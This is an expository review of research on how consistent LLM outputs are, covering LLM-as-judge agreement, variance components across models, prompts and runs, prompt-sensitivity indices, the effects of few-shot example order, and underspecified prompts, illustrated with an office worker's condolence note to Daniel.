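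Much of this difference came from the rating scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues counted ratings only as high or low, about 59% of the effect on coherence disappeared, and most of the original disagreements had been over a single point. A user who needs to know whether a note is acceptable will probably get steadier results from a yes-or-no question than from a mark out of five. This also supports Hua and colleagues' method, in which the judge only had to decide whether two answers matched.

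### Whether judges agree with readers

A judge can score consistently and still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) found that two small judges repeated their exact scores for over 90% of answers, but those scores correlated only weakly with people's. A model also can't always recognise its own good answers. An early test in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4's verdicts matched its own answers only 76% of the time.

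In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on long texts. In one task, the judge chose the better of two pieces of creative writing, with or without a list of criteria. In another, it decided whether a long piece of reasoning had reached the right conclusion, with or without the correct answer for comparison. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the judges agreed with the reference judgements. Guessing would score about 50% on the writing task.

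| Judge | Writing, no criteria | Writing, with criteria | Reasoning, no answer given | Reasoning, answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.1 | 50.8 | 40.2 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.7 | 57.2 | 70.9 | 82.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1 | 57.8 | 61.7 | 82.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.8 | 89.2 |

Giving the judges the correct answer made all of them much more accurate, while giving them criteria for good writing helped only GPT-5.2, and only slightly. Hua and colleagues always gave their judge the correct answer, which probably explains much of its close agreement with the students, but a writing task such as a condolence note has no correct answer to give.

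The writing pairs were hard because *Beyond Correctness* (2025), which supplied them, removed texts with serious errors and matched the remaining pairs for length, leaving trained annotators to choose on creativity, style and emotional effect. The 14 LLM judges in the original test agreed with the annotators only 53.9% of the time on average. A small model trained to predict preferences, which wrote out its reasoning first, reached 81.8% on the English pairs. The annotators' choices were therefore predictable, even though general-purpose judges predicted them poorly.

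Judges did better in *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which tested them on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from a Reddit forum and took readers' votes as the standard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose judge, agreed with the voters 73% of the time, compared with 56 to 60% for small open models and 78% for models trained on the forum's earlier votes. The two tests differ in who wrote the texts and who judged them, so it's hard to say which better predicts how a judge would rate everyday writing.

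Judging summaries is only sometimes easier. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, LLM judges came closest to agreeing with human experts on whether a summary's facts were right, with an alpha of 0.73. On fluency, agreement was much lower and sometimes worse than chance. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that their best judge matched the experts' coherence rating for 45% of summaries, while always answering 4 would have matched 35%. LLM judges seem most useful when they can check a summary or letter against something definite. A judge could probably confirm that a note addresses Daniel, but its rating of the tone deserves less trust.

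An LLM judge can also make outputs look more consistent than readers find them. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected ratings of 100 human-written stories and 100 stories from five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the human-written stories, the rank correlation between the judge and human raters was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge gave all 100 AI stories 5 out of 5 for creativity, while people gave them an average of 3.27, about the same as they gave the human-written stories. The study used only one judge, but a consistency test based on its creativity scores would have found no variation among 100 different stories.

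## How much variation comes from the prompt, the model and chance

Suppose the office worker drops the slogans and writes two new prompts for the note to Daniel. She runs each prompt four times, and a colleague scores every note from 1 to 5. (The scores are invented.)

| Prompt | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 2, 5, 3 | 3.5 |
| B | 3, 4, 2, 3 | 3.0 |

Prompt A's average is half a point higher, but scores for the same prompt differ by up to three points. The standard error estimates how much the gap between the averages would typically change if she repeated the whole test. It depends on the variance of each prompt's scores (1.67 for A and 0.67 for B) and on the number of runs:

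$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{1.67}{4}+\frac{0.67}{4}}\approx 0.76$$

The gap of 0.5 is smaller than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. A common rule of thumb is to distrust any difference less than twice its standard error. With scores this scattered, it would take about 37 runs of each prompt for a half-point gap to reach that threshold.

Most people run each prompt once, so they compare one of A's notes with one of B's. Of the 16 possible pairs, A wins eight, loses four and ties four, so a single comparison fails to favour A half the time.

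Repeated runs also make it possible to estimate how much of the variation comes from the prompts. With four runs each, chance alone would give the two averages a variance of about 0.29 (the mean of the within-prompt variances, 1.67 and 0.67, divided by four). Their actual variance is 0.125. Subtracting 0.29 from this gives a negative number, so the best estimate of the prompts' contribution is zero. If she had run each prompt only once, she couldn't have separated the effect of the prompts from chance.

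### A term for each source

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, point out that most evaluations also rely on one run per prompt. They applied the same kind of subtraction to many prompts and models at once, using a linear mixed-effects model:

$$Y_{mpr}=\mu+\alpha_m+\beta_p+(\alpha\beta)_{mp}+\varepsilon_{mpr}$$

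Here $Y_{mpr}$ is the score for run $r$ of prompt $p$ on language model $m$. The terms on the right add up to that score:

- $\mu$ is the average of all the scores.
- $\alpha_m$ is how far model $m$ tends to score above or below that average, whatever the prompt.
- $\beta_p$ is how far prompt $p$ tends to raise or lower scores, whatever the model.
- $(\alpha\beta)_{mp}$ is the interaction, the extra effect when a prompt suits one model better or worse than the first three terms predict.
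- $\varepsilon_{mpr}$ is the gap between one run and the average for its model and prompt, which is run-to-run variation.

Each of the last four terms has a variance, called a variance component. Dividing a component by the sum of all four components gives that source's share of the variation.

In December 2025, Haase and colleagues ran ten prompts 100 times each on 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, at each provider's default settings. The task was a standard test of creative thinking, which asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, here a plastic bottle. An automatic scorer rated the originality of every idea from 1 to 5, and each response received the average rating of its ideas. The researchers also counted the ideas.

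| Source | Share for originality | Share for number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Interaction | 12% | 11% |
| Run to run | 11% | 34% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5's originality scores show how the terms fit together. The overall average for originality was 3.62. Claude tended to score 0.08 above that, and a prompt that told the model it was "the most creative person on the planet" tended to add 0.27. Adding these gives 3.97, but Claude averaged 4.26 with that prompt, so the interaction was 0.29. Individual runs typically differed from 4.26 by about 0.11.

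For someone who uses only one model, the variation between models in the first row of the table doesn't matter. Chance then accounts for about 18% of the remaining variation in originality (10.6 of 59.1 percentage points) and 69% of the remaining variation in the number of ideas (33.7 of 48.8). Running each prompt once would therefore be a fair way to tell which prompt gives more original ideas, at least among prompts as different as these, but a poor way to tell which gives more ideas.

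The ten prompts had these average originality scores across the 12 models:

| Prompt | Originality |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 3.49 |
| Plain request with one example | 3.48 |
| Think step by step first | 3.46 |
| Spelling errors added | 3.48 |
| No titles or colons in the answer | 3.51 |
| Same information in a different order | 3.59 |
| Reworded request | 3.63 |
| Avoid generic ideas | 3.81 |
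| Think across different fields | 3.88 |
| Creative persona | 3.89 |

The added example, which suggested using the bottle to dispense yarn without tangling, brought no significant gain on average, but it affected two models in opposite ways. It lowered Gemma 3 27B's score from 3.30 to 3.19 and raised Mistral Nemo's from 3.33 to 3.42. With 100 runs per prompt, chance is unlikely to explain either change. The experiment used one example from the same task, so it doesn't show what three unsuitable examples would do.

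The persona prompt raised originality but also tripled the variance between models, from 0.037 to 0.112. Grok 4.1's score rose from 3.52 to 4.39, while Llama 3.3 70B's rose only from 3.39 to 3.51. The persona also made some models less consistent from run to run. The standard deviation between Grok's runs rose from 0.09 to 0.15, though Gemini 3 Pro's fell slightly. A prompt that works well on one model may therefore do much less on another.

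### Why the shares change from study to study

The 41% and 36% figures apply only to these models, prompts and this one task. Three of the prompts (the persona, the different fields and the warning against generic ideas) account for most of the prompt effect. Without them, the variance between the prompts' averages falls by 86%. If the other components stayed the same, the prompt share would drop from 36% to less than 10%. These three prompts ask for more original answers, so much of the 36% comes from changing the request. Prompt sensitivity in the strict sense, where the intent stays the same, was much smaller.

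The model share also depends on which models were tested. Gemini 3 Pro scored so far above the rest that leaving it out would roughly halve the variance between models. The published confidence intervals don't reflect this dependence on the choice of prompts and models. The interval for the prompt share is narrow, from 35.8% to 37.1%, but Haase and colleagues calculated it by resampling runs of the same prompts and models. It therefore shows how precisely they measured the share for these ten prompts, but not whether the share would be similar for ten others.

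The low run-to-run share for originality also needs careful interpretation, because each score averages a whole list of ideas. With the plain request, GPT-5.2 gave about 177 ideas per response, and its scores had a standard deviation of 0.03. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 13 ideas, with a standard deviation of 0.10. Averaging more ideas tends to reduce chance variation, but it can't be the only factor, since GPT-5.1 gave even more ideas than GPT-5.2 and its scores varied more. This averaging doesn't help the office worker, who sends only one note.

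By contrast, the prompt's 4% share of the variance in the number of ideas makes its effect look too small. The persona prompt cut the average from 58 ideas to 20. Two GPT models that typically produced over 150 ideas dominate the variance, so a drop from 45 ideas to 15 in another model adds little to it. The prompt's share would probably be larger if changes were measured proportionally.

A program scored the ideas for originality, and longer ideas tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.35). After adjusting for length, Gemini 3 Pro still ranked first, but some other models changed rank. No one checked whether the ideas would work, which matters more when writing a condolence note than when listing ideas for a plastic bottle.

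Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, uses an equation with additional terms for the test item and the LLM judge. In ratings of whether 141 responses were safe, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the overall average, and the wording of the judge's instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. These shares aren't directly comparable with those of Haase and colleagues, because run-to-run variation mostly cancels out in an average over many items.

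One experiment could test all four views of inconsistency if its analysis included terms for both the request and the judge. If examples point models to the wrong task, changing the examples should account for much of the variation in whether notes are acceptable. If open-ended writing is inherently less reliable, run-to-run variation should be larger for letters than for summaries. If current models vary too little, run-to-run variation should be small for all kinds of writing. If scoring methods exaggerate the instability, much of the apparent variation should come from the judge.

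### Where to spend the runs

The same equations help with planning a test. For one request on one model, suppose the office worker tries $V$ wordings with $R$ runs of each. A simplified version of Messing's formula gives the uncertainty in her average score:

$$\text{Var}(\text{average})=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{VR}$$

More runs of the same wording reduce only the second part. If the prompt variance is 0.25 and the run-to-run variance is 1 (both invented), 12 runs could give any of these results:

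| Design | Variance of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 12 runs | 0.33 |
| 4 wordings, 3 runs each | 0.15 |
| 12 wordings, 1 run each | 0.10 |

The last design estimates the average most precisely, but it can't separate the effect of wording from chance. The middle design can, though it estimates the average less precisely, so it is better for deciding whether to keep editing the prompt or run it again.

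Researchers appear to disagree about whether repeated runs are worth the cost. Messing found them poor value on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where differences between questions caused about 80% of the uncertainty. A plan that ran every question three times had 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of one that first added questions and then wordings. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that averaging over repeated runs can make comparisons much more sensitive. Wang splits the variance into two parts:

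$$\text{total variance}=\text{variance between questions}+\text{variance between runs}$$

Messing was estimating one model's accuracy, which depends heavily on which questions are in the test. Wang was comparing pairs of models on the same questions, so much of the difference in difficulty cancelled out and chance was typically the larger source of variation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the smallest significant gap fell from 11 percentage points to between 2 and 4 when Wang matched the questions and averaged over runs. The office worker's test is more like Wang's because she is comparing two prompts on the same request, so repeated runs should help her.

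### When one run stands for many

The single-run error can affect even large studies of recent models. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) made surface changes to benchmark questions, such as typos and rewording, and checked whether models still answered correctly. The models tested included commercial ones such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. For some models, these changes accounted for up to half of the variance in correctness. The rest came from some questions being consistently harder than others.

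Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and say that the figure is an upper limit. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, however the question is worded. If two wordings are run once each, one answer will still be right and the other wrong about 32% of the time ($2\times0.8\times0.2$), and someone running each wording only once would attribute all of this to the wording. Claude ran at temperature zero, which should have removed most, but not necessarily all, of the chance variation.

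Outputs can also be stable across repeated runs of a prompt and still change with its wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models chose important genes from a table of results. The paper reports highly stable choices across repeated runs of each prompt, but different choices for two similar prompts. One stressed statistical significance and the other effect size, so the intent wasn't quite the same. Still, someone who tested only one prompt would have seen almost no variation and might have trusted the selection too much.

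Stories show more variation between runs. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) ran the same story prompts three times on several open models and labelled the characters' main traits. The label for a character's complexity was the same in all three runs for 53.5% of prompts, but the label for closure, or whether the character's development is complete, was the same for only 3%. Models that keep reusing names like Elara may still vary in how they develop a character. These figures don't separate changes in the stories from errors in the labels.

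In reasoning tests, *ReasonBENCH* (2025) attributes only 0.6 to 1.2% of the variance to repeats. This share can be small even when a model's answers change between runs, because the model can get question 5 right and question 9 wrong on one run and do the reverse on the next, leaving its total unchanged. About a quarter of the variance remained unexplained after the analysis accounted for the question, the system and how well each system did on each question. That remainder probably includes much of the run-to-run variation on individual questions.

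### Measures that need no raters

Scoring hundreds of notes by hand is slow, so researchers often compare the texts automatically. The most common method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tested models on marketing tasks, collected ten responses to each prompt and averaged the distance between every pair:

$$D=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\bigr)$$

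$N$ is the number of responses, $v_i$ is the embedding of response $i$, and the cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Identical texts have a distance of 0.

Suppose the distance is 0.1 between any two letters (notes A, C and E) or between the two slogans, and 0.3 between a letter and a slogan. Four of the ten pairs are alike and six are mixed, so the average distance is 0.22. Five slogans would average 0.1, and so would five good letters. The measure would show that the original prompt produces two kinds of text, but not which kind Daniel should receive.

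To isolate the effect of wording, a user can measure the average distance between outputs from two different wordings and subtract the average distance between outputs from the same wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues used the same subtraction for LLM judges.

The distances can mislead. Texts on the same topic score as similar whatever their quality, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with metaphors that expressed different ideas. Contradictory statements can also score as very similar. *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (2026) gives the example of "the model is effective" and "the model is ineffective". A note that says the office worker met Daniel's mother might therefore score as nearly identical to one that says they didn't meet.

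Longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings, according to *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026), so a prompt can appear more consistent just because it produces longer letters. Ibrahim and colleagues add that their own diversity scores depend on the embedding model, so a distance of 0.2 from one study can't serve as a standard for another. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) compared automatic measures with people's ratings of consistency and found that none matched.

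POSIX, short for "prompt sensitivity index", uses the model's own probabilities instead. Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, collect one response $y_j$ to each of $N$ wordings $x_j$ and check how probable that response would have been under every other wording:

$$\psi=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{\bigl|\log P(y_j\mid x_i)-\log P(y_j\mid x_j)\bigr|}{L_j}$$

$L_j$ is the number of tokens in response $j$. The index for a whole dataset is the average of $\psi$ over all its requests. If two wordings lead to the same output distribution, every difference is 0 and so is the index, whichever texts the model produced. POSIX therefore avoids the single-run error, unlike embedding distance, which can be large just by chance.

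The index takes a lot of computation. With 21 wordings, the model has to calculate 441 probabilities for each request, or about 2.2 million for 5,000 requests. The user also needs access to the probability of a given text under a given prompt, which many commercial services don't provide.

POSIX could also miss the problem in the slogan prompt. In the invented example from the section on task guessing, a clearer request cut the share of slogans from one in three to one in nine, so the probability of a letter rose from 2/3 to 8/9. If each wording produces a 30-token letter, and the wording affects only the choice between letter and slogan, the index is $\log(4/3)/30$, or only about 0.01, even though one prompt fails three times as often as the other. Dividing by length shrinks a difference that comes from a single early choice. Conversely, a harmless change of style throughout the letter could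 raise the index.

PromptSensiScore takes account of quality. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, define it as the average difference in score between every pair of wordings of the same request:

$$S=\frac{\sum_{i<j}|Y(p_i)-Y(p_j)|}{N(N-1)/2}$$

$Y(p_i)$ is the score for the response to wording $i$, from 0 to 1. If 11 of 12 wordings lead to a correct answer, 11 of the 66 pairs of wordings disagree, so $S$ is 0.17. If only nine do, $S$ is 0.41. The PromptSensiScore is the average of $S$ over all requests.

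The scores can come from an answer key when one exists, but open-ended text such as a letter needs a person or an LLM judge, so the measure is then only partly automatic. Twelve unacceptable notes would also get a perfect 0, a weakness the measure shares with the consistency formula of Rabanser and colleagues. If each wording is run only once, its score still includes chance variation.

On a set of difficult requests, rewording the request changed the judged quality of responses by about 0.25 on average. The average gap in quality between a small Llama 3 model and one almost nine times its size was 0.275. Rewording seemed to matter nearly as much as switching between the two models, though chance and the judge probably contributed to both differences. All the models in these tests of POSIX and PromptSensiScore date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are outdated, even if the formulas are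 still useful.

### Why wording matters

One explanation is that wording matters most when the model's top options are almost equally probable. In a multiple-choice test of three small models, Zhuo and colleagues found less prompt sensitivity on questions where the model gave a high probability to its top answer. If one option has a probability of 95%, a small shift won't change the answer, but at 51% it can. The same can happen with the condolence prompt when letters and slogans are about equally probable.

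Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, looked for a cause inside models. A language model processes a prompt in a series of layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers, $h$. For two prompts with the same meaning, the change in the next token's log probability has an approximate upper limit:

$$|\Delta\log P|\;\lesssim\;\lVert\nabla_h\log P\rVert\times\lVert\Delta h\rVert$$

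The first factor is how strongly the output responds to small changes in those numbers, and the second is how far apart the two prompts' lists are. In a small Llama 3.2 model, this distance grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the last. But in an image classifier, the lists for pictures of the same kind moved closer together through most of the layers. Liu and Chu conclude that language models become sensitive to wording because they spread equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them.

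They also forced the two lists to be equal at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced prompt sensitivity. This supports their explanation, but making the internal numbers equal would probably make the outputs more alike whatever had caused the gap. A high upper limit also doesn't mean the actual change is large, and distances may grow partly because the numbers get bigger in later layers. The models had at most 4 billion parameters. The analysis covers only the next token, so it doesn't show how a whole letter changes.

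Different prompt changes matter for different tasks. In the *Brittlebench* tests of multiple-choice questions, the most harmful typos and spacing changes lowered accuracy by 6 to 9 points. The most harmful paraphrases lowered it by little more than one point, except with GPT-5, which lost 5.7. In the *POSIX* tests of open-ended requests, paraphrases had the largest effect on six of the eight models. These results are compatible because a paraphrase can change how a model phrases its answer without making the answer wrong. In the plastic-bottle study, typos had almost no effect on originality, so their effect on accuracy may not extend to creative tasks.

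The largest recent study, *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2026), examined the wording of prompts. (This is a different team from the one behind the Bayesian account of few-shot prompting.) Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrote each of 12,000 instructions ten times, giving 132,000 prompts including the originals. The rewrites paraphrased the instruction, surrounded it with irrelevant text, changed its style, made it vaguer or added errors. A Qwen model responded once to each prompt, and Grok 4 Fast scored the responses from 1 to 100.

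Instructions with higher average scores had less variation between versions. The fitted line was

$$\text{average score}=93.6-1.083\times\text{standard deviation}$$

so a standard deviation of 5 goes with an average of about 88, and one of 20 with an average of about 72. The fit explains 70% of the variance in average scores. The researchers call this a scaling law, but some of the pattern follows from how the scores work. If ten responses score 90 and one scores 35, that single failure lowers the average to 85 and raises the standard deviation from 0 to 16.6. Scores can't exceed 100, so an instruction with a very high average has little room to vary.

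With only one response per version, the study also can't separate the effect of wording from chance. Its scoring method may have added variation, since the judge had to give different scores for even subtle differences. A vaguer rewrite may also change the task, in which case a different response isn't a sign of excessive sensitivity.

The comparison of wording is more informative. Instructions with high, stable scores more often contained specialist terms and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast". The researchers then added such features to prompts, which is a better test of whether they affect scores. For coding, the standard deviation of the judge's scores fell from 13.0 to 7.7 and the average rose from 77.2 to 83.2. For creative writing, the standard deviation fell from 9.1 to 4.3, but the average also fell, from 78.9 to 72.6.

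This suggests that some prompt sensitivity comes from requests that can be read in several ways. In one of the coding examples, the original prompt asks for a function to sort a list, while the improved version names a particular sorting method. The improved version allows fewer different answers because it specifies the method instead of leaving it to the model. This may not make the code any worse, but in creative writing, the judge's lower scores suggest that the added directions also ruled out some of the better texts.

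## Whether better examples or fuller instructions make the output steadier

The office worker can try to make her prompt's output steadier by changing the examples or by describing the note she wants more fully. Researchers have tested both methods, though mostly on tasks with right answers. Their results also help test the explanations for the failures, since replacing the slogans should help a lot only if the slogans caused them.

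### Order and repetition

The order of the examples alone could once greatly change how well a few-shot prompt worked. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative" and asked it to label others. Its accuracy ranged from 54.3%, little better than guessing, to 93.4%, depending on the order of the four reviews.

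They traced much of this to two biases. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the examples and labels that came near the end. In one prompt, most of the examples were positive but the last was negative, and the model called nearly 90% of the new reviews negative. The model also repeated answers from the examples too often when it had to supply a fact, such as someone's birthplace. The right answer matched one of the four example answers 24.7% of the time, but the model gave one of them 50.2% of the time.

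Every example in the slogan prompt, including the last, has the same form. If these biases apply to the form of a text as well as to labels, both would make another slogan more likely.

Zhao and colleagues measured the bias by replacing the review with "N/A", which is neither positive nor negative. With one prompt, the model still gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. To correct for this, they divided each label's probability by its probability for "N/A". Suppose a real review gets 60% for "positive" and 40% for "negative". The corrected scores are 0.60/0.618 = 0.97 and 0.40/0.382 = 1.05, so the label changes to "negative". This correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. It works because there are only a few labels, so it can't be applied in the same way to condolence notes, because there are too many possible notes to list.

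In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four examples and found no rule for picking a good one. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with a GPT-2 model and 51.6% with a smaller GPT-2. Adding examples raised accuracy but left much of the variation. Larger models varied less, but only on some tasks. On film reviews, the standard deviation was 10.7 points for a small GPT-3 and 0.6 for the largest, but it was still 7.3 for the largest when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones.

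These models are now old, and the effect seems to be smaller in newer ones. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 later models, including Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 nano, on classification and maths, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. Changing the order gave an average standard deviation in accuracy of 2.0 points, and changing the examples gave 2.3. With 500 test questions, two points is about ten answers. GPT-5 nano, however, was more sensitive to the order of its examples (2.3 points) than to the choice of them (2.0).

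A developer with a few hundred questions and known answers can find a good order for the examples by trial. For classification, trying 16 to 32 orders recovered over 98% of the best order's accuracy. But an order that worked well on one set of maths problems did no better than a random order on another. Someone writing a single note has no test set, so she has little reason to spend time on the order.

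### What the first example does

Two of the 2024 studies of prompt sensitivity found that examples made models less sensitive to wording and layout. In the POSIX tests, Chatterjee and colleagues gave small models multiple-choice questions in different layouts, with up to three examples. The table shows the sensitivity index, which is 0 when the layout makes no difference.

| Examples in the prompt | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
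|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | 1.22 | 1.46 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.20 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 1.13 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 1.10 |

For the first two models, a single example produced nearly all of the reduction in sensitivity. The third, which its developers had trained to follow instructions, improved much less. Zhuo and colleagues found a similar reduction on two sets of questions, and larger models benefited more as the number of examples rose to seven. On school science questions, the examples reduced sensitivity even though they hardly improved accuracy.

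The finding has held up on newer open models. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, developed a measure that looks behind the final answer and applied it to 50 models. They split a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from words and combinations of words. In "He is a green hand", for example, "green" and "hand" together push the model towards the meaning "beginner". For each important contribution $I$, they compared two versions of the prompt:

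$$\text{change}=\frac{|I_1-I_2|}{(|I_1|+|I_2|)/2}$$

The result is 0 if the contribution stays the same and 2 if it reverses direction. For example, one question asked which animal does not lay eggs. When the layout changed from "Answers" to "ANSWERS", the joint contribution of "lay" and "eggs" went from 0.62 to 0.61, giving a result of about 0.03. The joint contribution of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" went from 0.52 to −0.06, giving a result of 2, and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one.

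Averages for the 50 models ranged from 1.27 to 1.75. In every model that Qin and colleagues tested with examples, the examples lowered the average, and in most of those models the first example lowered it most. The result also held on open-ended requests and when they paraphrased the prompts. But most of the important contributions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same, so the measure isn't a failure rate, and a user might never notice a high score or a reduction in it.

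All these studies used examples of the same task the model then had to do. The task-guessing account explains why such examples helped and predicts that unsuitable ones will hurt. The table illustrates this with the invented probabilities from the earlier slogan calculation. It gives the predicted share of slogans for the original request and for the clearer one, which asks for a letter of three or four sentences.

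| Examples | Original request | Clearer request | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.4% | 3.9 |
| Three condolence notes | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5 |
| Three slogans | 33.3% | 11.1% | 22.2 |

When the examples are three slogans, the two tasks have similar weights, so a small change in the wording of the request has a large effect. The wording hardly matters with three condolence notes, because they make the task clear. The general advice that "examples make prompts more robust" could therefore mislead the office worker, since her examples may be making her prompt more sensitive to wording.

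### How much of an example the model needs

Shortening the examples probably won't fix this. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour, 2026) describes a program that deleted part of a prompt's examples, checked whether the output still matched the original, and restored the part if it didn't. The program then repeated this with smaller and smaller parts. Six open models, with between 8 and 72 billion parameters, had to turn programming requests into logical statements.

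On average, the program could delete 65.3% of the characters. With Llama 3.3 70B at temperature zero, it deleted 87.3%. It most often removed explanations of how one example related to the next, and was more likely to keep the labels and logical expressions. The example's basic structure mattered most, much as Min and colleagues had found that format mattered more than correct labels. A slogan is nearly all structure, so shortening "A desk lamp that dims itself in the evening" to "Desk lamp" would still leave the slogan, which is the part that makes outputs vary.

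The short prompts were also less dependable than they looked. Each had passed a repeat check during trimming, but in ten further runs at temperature zero, only four of the six models reproduced the original result every time. One Mistral model wrote a required expression in only one of the ten runs. Some of the short prompts also failed on other models.

This was a single case study of a very formal task, so it is weak evidence about copying a writer's style, where the prose the program removed may be what the model needs. Alfageeh and colleagues didn't test that, and neither did the other studies of examples in this section. A writer who wants notes in her own voice should therefore be cautious about trimming her samples.

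### Examples or instructions

The slogan prompt has no instructions beyond the request itself. Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* that many reports of prompt sensitivity come from prompts like this, which barely explain the task. They compared ten minimal prompts with ten that described the task and listed the possible answers, testing both kinds with and without examples. The table shows how often the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote the right label, with the standard deviation across the ten prompts in brackets.

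| Prompt | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 14.2% (15.4) | 8.6% (14.2) |
| Minimal, with examples | 58.1% (22.1) | 78.0% (2.7) |
| Instruction | 91.3% (1.3) | 68.0% (5.2) |
| Instruction, with examples | 91.3% (1.3) | 68.0% (5.1) |

An instruction worked better for film reviews, and examples worked better for news topics. Pecher and colleagues conclude that examples were the most consistent remedy across their tests, but this depends partly on the scoring. For the minimal film-review prompts, adding examples cut the standard deviation from 4.0 to 0.4 when they compared the probabilities of the labels, but raised it from 15.4 to 22.1 when they scored the model's written answers.

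The scores in the last two rows match almost exactly on both tasks, which is suspicious because adding examples to an instruction should have changed them at least a little. Someone should repeat this comparison before concluding that examples add nothing to a good instruction.

The minimal film-review prompts also support the view that scoring methods exaggerate instability. With these prompts, the model wrote the right label in only 14.2% of its answers, but assigned that label the higher probability 84.8% of the time. It could evidently do the task but mostly failed to answer in the expected form. As further evidence, Pecher and colleagues found that a simple classifier could usually recover the right label from the numbers in the models' middle layers, even with a minimal prompt.

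That fits the office worker's case, in which a model that can write a letter produces a slogan. But the models in the study are now old, and the largest had 13 billion parameters. They also ran at temperature zero, so the standard deviations measure differences between prompts, not between runs.

### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Note E went wrong because the office worker never mentioned that she hadn't met Daniel's mother. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, call this underspecification, meaning that a prompt leaves out requirements that matter, so several conflicting outputs fit it. They studied it in prompts for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions.

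They collected 20 requirements for each task from published prompts, brainstorming by GPT-4o and an analysis of faulty outputs. A requirement then stayed on the list if at least one of three people thought it was important. A product description, for instance, had to mention three benefits, avoid Markdown formatting and be easy to skim. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements, rotated so that each one was left out equally often. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and o3-mini wrote the outputs, and programs or LLM judges checked each requirement. A person who reviewed 1,095 of these checks agreed with 95.6% of them.

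Models often met requirements that the prompt didn't mention. In 41.1% of cases, they met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. They were good at guessing format requirements (70.7%), worse at style (32.0%), and worst at requirements that apply only in some situations (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather. On average, leaving a requirement out lowered the rate at which models met it by 22.6 points.

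The rate at which a model met an unstated requirement also varied more across prompts, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, more than twice the figure for stated requirements. The gap widened when stated requirements that conflicted with each other were excluded. The standard deviation was then 0.8 points for stated requirements and 7.1 or 7.9 for unstated ones (the paper gives both figures).

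Chance explains only part of this. Each rate came from 100 outputs, one for each test input. If a model met a requirement half the time at random, its rate would have a standard deviation of 5 points between identical prompts. At a rate of 98%, the standard deviation would be only 1.4 points. Unstated requirements tend to have middling rates, so they should vary more even if the prompt has no effect. But chance alone can't produce an average above 5 points, so the prompts must have made some difference. Which other requirements the prompt states seems to affect whether the model meets the missing one.

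Model updates can also change the defaults a user relies on, even when her prompt stays the same. After updates, 5.9% of unstated requirements became at least 20 points less likely to be met, nearly twice the share for stated requirements. One update of GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim.

### Why a longer list can be worse

Models met requirements less often when the prompt stated more of them. They met a single stated requirement 98.7% of the time, but with 19 requirements the average rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama 3.3 70B. Some requirements conflicted, but models also missed ones with no obvious conflict. For example, GPT-4o's rate for using analogies and examples fell by 81.3 points.

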